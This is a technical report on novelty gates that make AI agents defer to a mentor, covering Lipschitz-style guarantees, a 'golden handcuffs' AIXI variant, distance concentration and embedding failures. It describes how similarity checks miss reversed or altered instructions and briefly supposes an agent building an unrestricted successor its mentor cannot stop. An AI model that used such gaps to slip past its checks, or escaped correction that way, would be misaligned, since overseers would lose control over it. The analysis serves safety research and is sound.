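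The VC dimension, one measure of learnability, is the largest number of inputs that a class of policies can label in every possible combination. For example, the class "delete a log if it is older than *k* days", with one policy for each *k*, has a VC dimension of 1. A single log can get either label, but no policy in the class deletes the newer of two logs and keeps the older one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary can choose every input exactly, Plaut and colleagues require a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that is infinite for thresholds on a continuous scale.

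### The algorithm

For each input, the algorithm applies a candidate policy to get a proposed action and computes the distance to the nearest suitable precedent.

The candidate comes from a version of Hedge, a standard learning method. Hedge assigns a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of the class and usually draws one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The agent asks the mentor on a small random share of steps, and policies that disagreed with the answer lose weight. This keeps the number of wrong proposals low.

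Next, the agent considers only the inputs on which an earlier distance check led it to ask the mentor, and on which the mentor chose the action now proposed. If the nearest of these is too far from the current input, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the action. By local generalization, the loss from a wrong action that passes this check is at most *L* times the threshold distance.

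This is a novelty gate with a mentor as its fallback, but it improves on PI-SRL's gate by checking whether the action is familiar in the current state, whereas PI-SRL checks only whether the state is familiar. If the mentor has always braked near a certain wall, the agent can't treat those occasions as evidence that accelerating there is safe.

If the threshold shrinks at the right rate as *T* grows, both regret and the share of questions go to zero. The algorithm doesn't need *L* as an input, because the threshold depends only on *T* and the number of dimensions *n*.

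*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward when some actions cannot be undone. Its example is a choice between two untried actions, one leading to permanent heaven and the other to permanent hell. An agent that can learn only by trying has no way to choose between them. With a mentor, local generalization and a learnable policy class, the paper's agent earns nearly as much reward per step on average as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

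With *n* dimensions, the number of questions over *T* steps grows like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 178,000 questions with 3 dimensions, 588,000 with 12 and 991,000 with 768, a common size for a text embedding. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large *n* and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded experience could improve the bounds considerably.

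### What happens without local generalization

The later paper defends local generalization at some length, partly because the guarantee fails without it. The 2024 paper proves this by again dividing the numbers from 0 to 1 into many sections. The mentor takes action 1 in one secret section and action 0 everywhere else, and a single departure from the mentor's choice is fatal.

This policy is easy to describe, and its class has a finite VC dimension. But with 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has at least a 90% chance of never asking in the secret section. Over a million random steps, it will land there about 100 times. If it takes action 0 wherever it hasn't asked, it dies on the first of these visits. If it instead tries action 1 in a section where it hasn't asked, that section is almost certainly the wrong one.

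The earlier impossibility proof used a complicated mentor in a smooth world, while this one uses a simple mentor in a world with cliffs. A distance gate that rarely triggers requests for help needs protection against both complicated mentors and cliffs. Commands on a server look much more like the world with cliffs.

### Two commands, 0.02 apart

In an invented example, an agent's input is an embedding of its transcript, which ends with the command it proposes to run. The mentor would approve "delete the staging database", which is safe, and refuse "delete the production database", which would be ruinous, though the two inputs are 0.02 apart.

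Suppose the agent borrows the approval of the staging command and applies it to the production command. Refusing has a payoff of 1 and approving has a payoff of 0, so the loss is 1. Local generalization then requires

1 ≤ *L* · 0.02, and therefore *L* ≥ 50

To keep the loss from borrowed advice below 0.01 per step, the agent needs a precedent within 0.01/50 = 0.0002, a hundredth of the distance between the two commands. If harmless rewordings of a command typically lie 0.005 apart, almost none of them will have a precedent that close, and the agent will ask almost every time.

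A limit of 0.01 on the loss per step is also loose. If the agent lost that much on each of 100 steps, its chance of survival would fall to 37%. Keeping the total loss over 100 steps to about 0.01 would require precedents within a distance of 0.000002.

Because *L* has to hold everywhere, one bad pair also sets the constant for the whole space. The agent would have to be as cautious about listing folders as about deleting databases. A designer could use a smaller constant for commands that only read files, but then the designer is judging commands by their consequences, and the distance contributes less.

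The algorithm never uses *L*, but the constant still affects how long the guarantee takes to become informative. In the later paper, the threshold is *T* to the power −1/(*n* + 1). With only three dimensions, it takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ steps to fall to 0.0002. With 768 dimensions, it is still about 0.98 after a million steps. The proven limit on the loss from one mistake is then 50 × 0.98 = 49, which places no constraint on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem remains true, but no real deployment would last long enough to benefit from it.

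### "Some embedding need only exist"

Plaut and colleagues answer examples of this kind in the later paper, where they compare two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, that normally carry similar cancer risks. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, an encoding that records size as a single number would violate local generalization, but a better encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. The inputs can be any encoding of the agent's situation, so it is enough that a suitable one exists, and the agent needn't know which. By the same reasoning, the 0.02 in the invented example shows only that the embedding was poor.

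That is correct, but an encoding that satisfies local generalization exists for any mentor. We can number the mentor's possible actions and place each situation at the number of the action the mentor would take there. Situations that call for the same action then coincide, and borrowing advice between them causes no loss. Situations that call for different actions are at least 1 apart, and the loss can't exceed 1, so local generalization holds with *L* = 1. To compute distances in this encoding, however, the agent would have to know what the mentor would say, and then it would have no reason to ask.

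Plaut and colleagues say that the agent needs only a "nearest-neighbor distance oracle", which returns the distance from the present state to the nearest relevant precedent. They argue that this is easier than constructing the whole encoding, and it may well be, but the distance still has to be measured in the suitable encoding. They acknowledge that computing it perfectly is like having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has.

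An approximate distance would be good enough if it never understated the suitable distance by more than a known factor. If that factor were 3, for example, the possible loss would at most triple. Overstating the distance only leads to extra questions. The 2024 paper suggests that an ordinary out-of-distribution score could serve as this distance, but such scores have no guaranteed limit on how far they understate the suitable one. A score of 0.02 for the production command, where the suitable distance is 1, is too low by a factor of 50.

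The agent must also be able to observe whatever makes one situation more dangerous than another. Plaut and colleagues assume that it observes the full state, and they list this assumption among the limitations of their work. The live server and the practice copy have identical transcripts, so the distance between them is 0. Borrowing advice from one for use on the other can still cause a loss of 1, so no finite *L* is large enough.

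### When far away is still safe

The Lipschitz condition is also only one, fairly weak kind of regularity. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives an example in which distance greatly exaggerates the difficulty. The task is to predict a function of *x*² + *y*² that repeats with a period of 2π, from training data covering about 0.61 of a period. For 56.3% of the distant test points, shifting by whole periods leads back to a value that the training data cover. A formula learned from the data predicted these points with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶, but a nearest-neighbour detector rejected all of them.

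Refusing was a mistake only for a system that had the formula. A group of six neural networks trained on the same task did about equally badly on these points and on the rest, so the alarm was right for the networks. An agent that reliably follows a rule such as "never delete the only copy" is more like the system with the formula. The rule applies equally to servers the agent has seen and servers it hasn't, and a measure of distance from past servers can't reflect that.

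### A guarantee without a distance

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) define novelty using yes-or-no descriptions of events, such as "a production database has just been deleted", instead of distances. This description separates the staging and production commands no matter how close they are in an embedding.

Their idealized agent is a variant of AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses actions with the highest expected reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior beliefs allow rewards as low as −*P*, where *P* is a large number. (The paper calls this number *L*, but this report already uses *L* for the Lipschitz constant.) The term "golden handcuffs" describes the agent's situation after a long run of good rewards, when it expects more of them and so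 has little to gain from trying something new and potentially a great deal to lose.

A mentor, either a person or a trusted AI system, takes over whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability *q* to receiving −*P* forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (*P* + 1)*q*, so the mentor takes over once *q* reaches 2/(*P* + 1). For *P* = 999, that threshold is 0.2%.

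A new kind of event raises *q* because the agent considers some environments that behave exactly like the real one until a certain event happens and then give a reward of −*P* forever. Past experience can't rule these out, because the event has never happened. If a short program can recognize the event, the environment triggered by it also has a short program and so carries substantial weight. The agent therefore measures novelty by the length of the shortest program that would read the history and halt at exactly the moment the event happens.

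Ebtekar and Cohen derive a guarantee from this. Let *K(E)* be the length in bits of the shortest program that decides whether event *E* has just occurred. If

*P* ≥ 2^(*K(E)* + *C*)

for a certain constant *C*, the agent will never bring about *E* by its own choice until a mentor has done so. This holds for all sufficiently simple events at once, and nobody has to list them. If no mentor has ever deleted a production database, the agent won't be the first, provided that *P* is large enough for the description.

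A larger *P* can extend the protection past the first occurrence. If *P* is 100 times the minimum, the first nine occurrences must all come from mentors. But each additional bit needed to describe a harmful event doubles the *P* required, so an event that takes 100 more bits to describe than another requires a *P* about 10³⁰ times as large.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of these safety takeovers is finite, with a limit proportional to *P*. Mentors also take control at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. Over time, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on almost all steps.

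This approach has considerable drawbacks. No computer can run the ideal agent. The agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it would also refuse to be the first to achieve something valuable that its mentors can't do. Some simple firsts have no practical meaning, such as the recorded history reaching a round number of bits. The guarantee is also only as good as the mentors. And the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop.

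In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) examines which results still hold when a learned predictor replaces the ideal one, using a simplified version with a finite number of steps. Let *b* be the most that the learned and ideal predictors can differ in the probability they give to any event. Agents using the two predictors are certain to agree on whether to call the mentor only if the ideal expected value differs from the threshold by more than (*P* + 1)*b* plus an allowance for planning errors. With *P* = 999 and *b* = 0.002, the gap must exceed 2. No value above the threshold of −1 can meet this condition, because the highest possible value is 1. Only ideal values below −3 can meet it, and there the ideal agent would call the mentor anyway. A cautious agent that allowed for this error would call the mentor at every step. Raising *P* to cover more events requires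 the learned predictor to be more accurate.

The accuracy is also hardest to guarantee in unfamiliar situations, where the agent needs it most. If training reaches a situation with probability *p*, Suwandi's limit on the prediction error there is the overall training error divided by *p*. This gives no limit for a situation that never came up in training. The ideal agent becomes cautious in new situations because its prior covers every computable possibility, but a trained network might predict high rewards there with complete confidence.

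## What happens to distances in many dimensions

A text embedding usually has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In spaces that large, the distances between random points tend to become nearly equal, which researchers call distance concentration. Concentration hides some changes from a novelty gate built on embeddings but makes others much easier to detect, so the claim some people make that distance is meaningless in high dimensions is too strong.

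### The gap between the nearest and farthest points

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved the best-known result about this effect. They consider a random query point and a fixed number of random data points. Let *D* be the distance from the query to one of the data points, and let *p* be any positive constant. The relative variance is

Var(*D*^*p*) / (E[*D*^*p*])²

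where E is the average and Var is the variance. Suppose this ratio goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows. Then for any ε above zero, the probability that

farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance

goes to 1. With ε = 0.01, for example, the farthest point will almost certainly end up at most 1% farther away than the nearest.

This happens because variations in the individual coordinates average out. The squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term for each coordinate. If the *d* terms are independent and similar in size, the sum's mean grows in proportion to *d*, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √*d*. Its relative variance (the variance divided by the squared mean) therefore shrinks like 1/*d*.

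Beyer and colleagues also simulated a million points spread evenly through a cube. In one dimension, the farthest point was around ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. In 10 dimensions the ratio was on the order of ten, and in 20 dimensions it was four.

Distances can concentrate even when the coordinates aren't independent. In another simulation, every coordinate was correlated with every other, and the distances concentrated almost as quickly. But when the points lay on a plane inside the larger space, the ratio stayed about the same as in two dimensions, even with 100 coordinates.

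Nearest neighbours also remain meaningful if the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one of them. This is of limited help to a novelty gate, because a novel state may fall outside every cluster. Beyer and colleagues note that choosing the nearest cluster then has the same problem as choosing the nearest point.

### A Gaussian cloud in 3 and 1,024 dimensions

Suppose each coordinate of a familiar state independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The familiar states then form a round cloud, and the gate scores a state's novelty by its distance from the cloud's centre.

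In 3 dimensions, this distance averages about 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.67. In 1,024 dimensions, it averages about 32, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The average squared distance equals the number of dimensions, and √1,024 = 32. In 1,024 dimensions, nearly all the points therefore lie in a thin shell, with practically none near the centre.

The gate's threshold lets 95% of familiar states pass, so it is 2.8 in 3 dimensions and 33.2 in 1,024. The table gives the typical distance and the share of states that trigger an alarm after two kinds of change.

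| Change | 3 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6; 5% alarms | 32.0; 5% alarms |
| Shift of 3 on one axis | 3.3; 71% alarms | 32.1; 7% alarms |
| Shift of 0.5 on every axis | 1.8; 10% alarms | 35.8; 99.9% alarms |

In 1,024 dimensions, a shift of 3 on one axis adds 9 to the average squared distance. The typical distance rises from 32 to about 32.14, or by a fifth of a standard deviation. A shift of 0.5 on every axis adds 1,024 × 0.25 = 256, which raises the typical distance to about 35.8, an increase of more than five standard deviations.

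The gate therefore misses a large change in one coordinate but catches a small change in all of them, because it depends on the total length of the shift. A shift of 0.5 on each of 1,024 axes has a length of 16. In 1,024 dimensions, a shift on a single axis must reach about 8.7 for the gate to catch it half the time, compared with 2.4 in 3 dimensions.

### Why concentration doesn't make distance useless

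The theorem compares distances from a single query, whereas a gate compares one query's score with the scores of other queries. Suppose the gate stores 10,000 points from the Gaussian cloud in 1,024 dimensions. For an ordinary new point, the nearest stored point is about 42 away and the farthest about 48. For a point shifted by 0.5 on every axis, those distances are about 44.5 and 51. In both cases the farthest stored point is only about 15% farther than the nearest. But the shift raises the nearest distance by roughly four times its normal variation, so a nearest-neighbour gate would detect it easily.

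Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel object that people lump several different problems together as the "curse of dimensionality" (*A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, 2012). In the accompanying tutorial, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2012), they conclude that the concentration of distances in itself isn't the main problem. They generated points with coordinates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and added an outlier at 0.9 on every axis, which became easier to see as the number of dimensions grew. Schubert reports that in 1,000 dimensions even the outlier's nearest neighbour was farther from it than any two ordinary points were from each other (*Generalized and Efficient Outlier Detection for Spatial, Temporal, and High-Dimensional Data Mining*, 2013).

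Zimek and colleagues worry more about irrelevant dimensions. If an outlier is unusual in only a few dimensions, random variation in the others can hide it. Schubert describes this in terms of signal and noise, saying that an extra dimension helps if it separates the outlier from the rest and hurts if it adds only noise.

A designer could try to avoid the noise by checking each coordinate separately, but every added axis is another chance for a false alarm. An ordinary point has only a 0.27% chance of lying more than three standard deviations out on a given axis, yet Zimek and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 independent axes, only 6.7% of ordinary points stay within three standard deviations on all of them. To keep false alarms at 5% over 1,024 axes, the gate would have to ignore anything within about 4.1 standard deviations on each axis. It could then catch half of all one-axis shifts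 of 4.1 standard deviations, whereas a gate based on overall distance needs a shift of 8.7 to do the same. However, it would miss most points shifted by 0.5 standard deviations on every axis.

Concentration also makes thresholds fragile. Zimek and colleagues point out that nearly identical scores may still rank points well but make it hard to choose a cutoff. In the 1,024-dimensional cloud, 8% of familiar points pass at a threshold of 31, and 92% pass at 33. A designer who reused the threshold of 33 for a similar cloud in 768 dimensions, where the typical distance is 27.7, would almost never get an alarm.

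### Hubs and antihubs

Nearest-neighbour gates have a further problem in high dimensions, which Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call hubness. They count how often each point appears among the *k* nearest neighbours of other points. The average count is always *k*, but in high dimensions a few points, called hubs, have very high counts, while others, called antihubs, have counts that are low or zero.

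Radovanović and colleagues measured this with the skewness of the counts, which is zero if the counts are distributed symmetrically and rises as a few points have much higher counts than the rest. For 10,000 random points from a Gaussian distribution, with *k* = 5 and Euclidean distance, the skewness rose from 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

The thin shell helps to explain why. If one stored point in the 1,024-dimensional cloud is 31 from the centre and another is 33, the first is closer to about 92% of all other points, despite the small difference. A point slightly inside the shell is therefore more likely to be a near neighbour of almost any query.

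An agent's gate might therefore judge many new sessions safe because they are close to a single stored one. If that stored session was a near miss that someone had recorded as safe, the mistake would affect many decisions. A gate may also raise false alarms for antihubs, which, as Zimek and colleagues note, can be far from most other points without being unusual in any other way.

It is less clear how often this happens with real embeddings. Radovanović and colleagues found skewed counts in most of 50 real data sets, including text represented by word counts. Data sets with more coordinates generally had more hubness (a rank correlation of 0.62), but the relationship was weaker than in the random data. The effect did not appear for random Gaussian points with cosine distance, which compares only directions, but they don't expect that exception to matter in most practical settings.

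### Correlated coordinates and intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a data set is, roughly, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. In real data, it is usually smaller than the number of coordinates. Radovanović and colleagues estimate it at about 8.5 for a set of handwritten digits with 216 coordinates, and at about 201 for a data set with 100,000 coordinates. They argue that hubness depends more on intrinsic dimension than on the number of coordinates.

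Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*, proved the converse of the 1999 theorem. If the gap between the nearest and farthest distances vanishes, the relative variance must go to zero, provided the sample is large enough for the average distance to lie between the smallest and largest distances in it. So if the relative variance stays above zero, some gap remains however many dimensions there are.

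Durrant and Kabán then show how correlation can keep it above zero. In the simplest version of their model, each coordinate is a multiple of one hidden factor plus independent noise. Suppose that the factor and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, and that a share *f* of the coordinates contains the factor while the rest contain only noise. As the number of coordinates grows, the relative variance of the squared distance from the centre approaches

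2 / (1 + 1/*f*)²

For *d* independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variance, the variance of the squared distance between two random points, divided by its squared mean, is 2/*d*. Suppose instead that some coordinates add a shared Gaussian factor to independent noise of the same variance, and the rest contain only noise. If every coordinate contains the factor, the ratio approaches 0.5 as *d* grows, the same as for 4 independent coordinates. The equivalent number is 9 if half of them contain it and 121 if a tenth do. Adding coordinates therefore does little to make distances more alike, as long as enough of them reflect the same underlying structure.

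A low intrinsic dimension isn't necessary to keep distances from concentrating, either. Durrant and Kabán give examples in which the number of hidden factors grows without limit but distances still don't concentrate, because each factor affects many coordinates and the coordinates remain widely correlated with one another.

They also compared gene measurements with text. In a cancer data set with 9,857 measurements per sample, half of the other samples were within 1.3 times the distance to the nearest neighbour, whichever sample was chosen. Distances varied much more among conference papers, each represented by 13,649 word counts. Part of the difference may be due to sample size, since there were 1,740 papers and only 25 cancer samples, and close neighbours are more likely in a larger collection. Word counts also differ from neural embeddings. Still, the comparison shows that the number of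 coordinates is a poor guide to how much distances concentrate.

### What Mahalanobis distance does to the spectrum

The spectrum of a data set is the list of its variances along its main directions. Mahalanobis distance rescales every direction to the same variance, which changes how the spectrum affects distances. This can make danger easier or harder to detect, depending on the directions in which dangerous situations differ from familiar ones.

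Suppose an embedding has 1,024 dimensions, of which 10 have a standard deviation of 10 and the rest a standard deviation of 1. The wide directions dominate Euclidean distance, which varies about as much as it would in a round cloud with 40 dimensions. A change of three standard deviations along a wide direction raises the average squared distance by 900, which is about two of the squared distance's own standard deviations. The same relative change along a narrow direction raises it by only 9, or 0.02 standard deviations.

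With Mahalanobis distance, either change raises the distance by 0.2 standard deviations. The gate becomes ten times as sensitive to the narrow direction and a tenth as sensitive to the wide one. It still can't reliably detect either change, because rescaling gives all 1,024 directions equal weight and brings back the concentration of distances that the uneven spectrum had reduced.

### The shell of safe prompts

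Ganguly and colleagues embedded 10,000 safe texts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, as lists of 1,024 numbers and measured each one's distance from the mean. The distances closely followed the curve for a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian, and 90% of the embeddings lay in a thin shell around the mean. For an exact Gaussian, this shell would lie between about 30.8 and 33.2 from the mean.

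This is good evidence that the calculation has some relevance to language models, but it is easy to overinterpret. Ganguly and colleagues' detector scales each embedding to length 1, and two points of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so distances around 32 require a further rescaling. If that step gives every direction a variance of 1, the average squared distance will be about 1,024, or 32 squared, whatever the data look like. Only the thinness of the shell would then provide information about the text.

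The original cloud probably isn't round. If it were, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance would rank every text identically, but in the same paper Euclidean distance separates safe from toxic text with an AUROC of 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance with an AUROC of 0.944.

Because of the shell, a state can also be too close to the centre. A point at the mean of the Gaussian cloud would be extremely unusual, but its novelty score would be zero, so a gate that flags only large distances would let it pass.

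### When length and spread mislead

Something similar happens with image classifiers. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines detectors that measure the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the nearest class average. The method treats each class as a Gaussian cloud with the same shape. If this assumption holds, the feature vectors of a class should all have nearly the same length in high dimensions.

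For one strong classifier, SwinV2-B, the lengths varied far more than this, both within and between classes. Images with longer feature vectors received higher novelty scores, whether or not the images were familiar. Many unfamiliar images had short vectors, so the detector accepted them. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar ones. With another classifier, whose vector lengths were close to the Gaussian prediction, it accepted 31.3%, although that classifier was slightly less accurate at its main task.

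The detector was particularly weak on plain black or single-colour images. These often activate the network only weakly and so produce short vectors, which the detector misclassifies as familiar. Müller and Hein fix much of this by scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the distance. This improved detection consistently across 44 image models.

Ganguly and colleagues already scale their text embeddings to length 1, so differences in length can't affect their detector. Distances still concentrate after scaling, because two random directions in 1,024 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Random points of length 1 are therefore about 1.41 apart, with a standard deviation of only 0.02.

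The spread of the novel states also affects their distance scores. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, splits a group's average squared distance from the reference mean into the squared distance of the group's centre and the group's spread around that centre. A group can therefore have a more distant centre than the familiar examples and still receive lower scores if its members lie close together. Saghir found this pattern in collections of toxic conversations and hate speech, using nine internal features of a language model. Saghir also mentions work by Janiak and colleagues (2026) on the spectrum, local intrinsic dimension and rescaling of lengths.

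The effect can cancel even the diffuse shift that was easy to detect in the Gaussian cloud. Suppose the novel states are again 0.5 away from the familiar mean on every axis, but their standard deviation on each axis is 0.8 instead of 1. Their typical distance is √(1,024 × (0.25 + 0.64)) = 30.2, less than the 32 typical of familiar states. A gate that also flagged unusually small distances would catch many of them. But if the standard deviation is 0.87, the tighter spread offsets the shift almost exactly, and no threshold on distance from the mean will separate the two groups.

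## What learned embeddings treat as near and far

Which texts end up close together in a real embedding depends on how the encoder, the network that produces the embedding, was trained. The calculations for random clouds don't show this. Training usually brings together texts on the same topic, but two commands on the same topic can have very different consequences.

### How training sets the distances

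*Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) describes the usual recipe. A developer collects pairs of related texts, for example a query *q* and a relevant passage *d*, and processes many pairs together in a batch. For the pair *i*, training reduces the loss

−log( *e*^(*s*(*q*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*s*(*q*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ)/τ) )

Here *s* is a similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss falls as a query moves towards its own passage and away from the other passages in the batch. A second stage adds hard negatives, which are wrong passages that closely resemble the right one.

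An invented example shows why hard negatives matter. Suppose τ is 0.05, the right passage has a cosine of 0.9 with the query, and 1,000 passages on other topics have a cosine of 0.3. The loss is then about 0.006, so once the topics are separated, training can barely reduce it further. Adding one hard negative with a cosine of 0.88 raises the loss to about 0.52. Training therefore does little to separate "delete the staging database" from "delete the production database" unless the data include contrasts of that kind.

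Many training sets don't systematically include passages on one subject that differ in a small but important detail. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, acknowledges this gap in its own data. Training used about 1.2 million pairs, mostly texts generated from the same topic, with the rest of each batch as negatives. There is also a theoretical reason to expect topics to dominate. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) assumes that documents are mixtures of topics and derives that each topic then has a centre in the embedding space, with every document lying among those centres.

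Developers can train for other distinctions, but this may involve a trade-off. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) used a language model to reverse the position of an argument while keeping most of its wording, and trained encoders on the results as hard negatives. It warns that making an encoder more sensitive to stance can make it worse at capturing topic. More varied training examples reduced this problem.

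### Negations, numbers and changed targets

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and added a negation of each first sentence, such as "The horse is not white" for "The horse is white". Where people had rated the original pair as very dissimilar, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the second sentence in 99.27% of cases. This is defensible, since a sentence and its negation share a topic. Among the pairs that people had rated as most similar, the negation was still closer than the second sentence in about 23% of cases.

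A harmless edit can also move an embedding further than a negation does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may" to "may very well" produced a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence produced 0.98.

Embeddings also represent numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) paired each of 1,000 questions with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the numbers were 20% and 5%. Across 13 encoders and 18 number formats, the correct answer was closer to the question 54% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. The best encoders reached about 70% on some formats, but the average for four-digit integers was at chance. For a server agent, the difference between deleting logs older than 3,650 days and deleting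 logs older than 3 days could matter a great deal.

Systems that reuse stored answers to similar questions have already made errors when the target of a question changed. In *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026), a request for the tonnage of Chillers 6 and 9 in the first week of December 2020 returned a stored answer about the percentage load of Chiller 6 in June 2020. A second model that checked the match had given it a score of 0.97. The paper concludes that no similarity threshold can fully solve the problem.

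*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) solved this problem, at least on its own test, by adding fixed rules based on knowledge of the business data. Similarity alone would have returned a wrong stored answer for all 146 queries that needed a new one. With the rules, the system returned no wrong stored answers and missed only 7 matches. This works well when a designer knows which details matter, such as the region and the time period, but those details are much harder to list for an agent that might do anything on a server.

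*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested whether encoders placed a translation closer to the original English sentence or to a version with a controlled change. Encoders had more trouble with antonyms, more general terms (such as "bird" for "penguin") and swaps of who did what to whom than with negation. Accuracy fell by about 15% when the test used paragraphs with one changed sentence instead of single sentences. The encoders were all fairly small, with fewer than 600 million parameters, but an agent's transcript is also far longer than a paragraph.

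### Wording against meaning

Frias (2026) suggests in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that encoders keep the difference between an instruction and its opposite, but the wording obscures it. This explains the results so far better than the possibility that encoders lose the difference.

Frias audited a deployed check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, the lowest of which scored 0.832. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in an instruction about patients with chest tightness left the similarity at 0.9608. A higher threshold would hardly have helped, because 15 faithful rewrites scored in the same range, between 0.869 and 0.993. The check did worst on changes of quantity and changes from "must" to "should".

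People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they paraphrase it. In Frias's data, a typical reversal had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for a full paraphrase. He therefore built a second test in which reversals and paraphrases had the same overlap. On this test, the two strongest encoder setups separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, while the setup used in the deployed check stayed around chance.

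So some embeddings contain the relevant difference, but a single threshold can't detect it, because the best cutoff typically moved by 0.26 depending on how much wording the two texts shared. Frias also tried a gate that took word overlap into account. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful rewrites, was 0.75 on one set of test texts but only 0.53 on another written in a separate session. The tests were small, with ten pairs in each category and one annotator, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

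A novelty gate can therefore place a harmless session in unusual words further from past experience than a familiar session with one disastrous change. The text of an action may also lack facts that determine whether it is harmful. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) names the user's authorization and the source of the instruction, which may be the user or a document that someone else planted.

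### Crowded spaces and arbitrary angles

Cosine similarity can also fail because of the shape of the embedding space. In an anisotropic space, most of the variation lies along a few directions, so the embeddings of unrelated texts point in almost the same direction. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 encoders and found this problem in nine of them. The most extreme was GPT-2, an early language model, where one of the 768 coordinates held 41% of the variance and random pairs of sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

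Most of the encoders trained to compare texts had well-spread spaces, and no other simple measure beat cosine on them by a useful margin. The crowded spaces came mainly from ordinary language models whose internal states Parupudi used without further training. A designer who builds a gate on the agent's own internal states could easily end up with a crowded space.

Removing the ten strongest directions from the nine crowded spaces raised the average correlation between cosine and the correct similarity labels from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions made little difference. On the well-spread encoders, removing the strongest directions slightly reduced accuracy, because those directions carried useful information.

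In some models, the angles between embeddings are arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings. For example, if a user has the embedding (2, 1) and two items have (1, 1) and (1, −1), the predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 3 and dividing the user's by 3 leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the cosine to 0.8. Dividing the items' first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the user's by 3 also leaves the predictions unchanged, but makes the cosine −0.8.

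Under one common training objective, all these versions fit the data equally well, so the data don't determine the cosine. Steck and colleagues show that one valid choice makes every item similar only to itself. A second objective, which penalizes the size of the user and item embeddings separately, gives a unique answer, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether it is the best one. They expect similar problems in deep networks, though their proof covers only linear models. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the more general point that changing the coordinates of a representation can preserve all its information while changing its cosines.

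Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from the training. If training keeps every embedding at length 1, a coordinate generally can't be rescaled without breaking that constraint. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 only after training doesn't help, because the coordinates already have arbitrary scales by then.

The proof fails in some special cases. If the only items are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps both at length 1 but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.5. A large and varied set of items would normally rule this out, so the reply holds for most practical purposes. But it shows only that the cosine is well defined. Frias's encoders included BGE and E5, two families that Parupudi lists as trained for cosine comparison, and no single threshold worked well for them either.

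### Similarity to the average safe response

A designer might try to avoid these problems by comparing each response with many safe ones at once. The simplest way is to average the embeddings of known safe responses and score a new response by its cosine similarity to that average. A recent detector for sleeper agents (models that misbehave only after a hidden trigger) uses this score. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested how well the score separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

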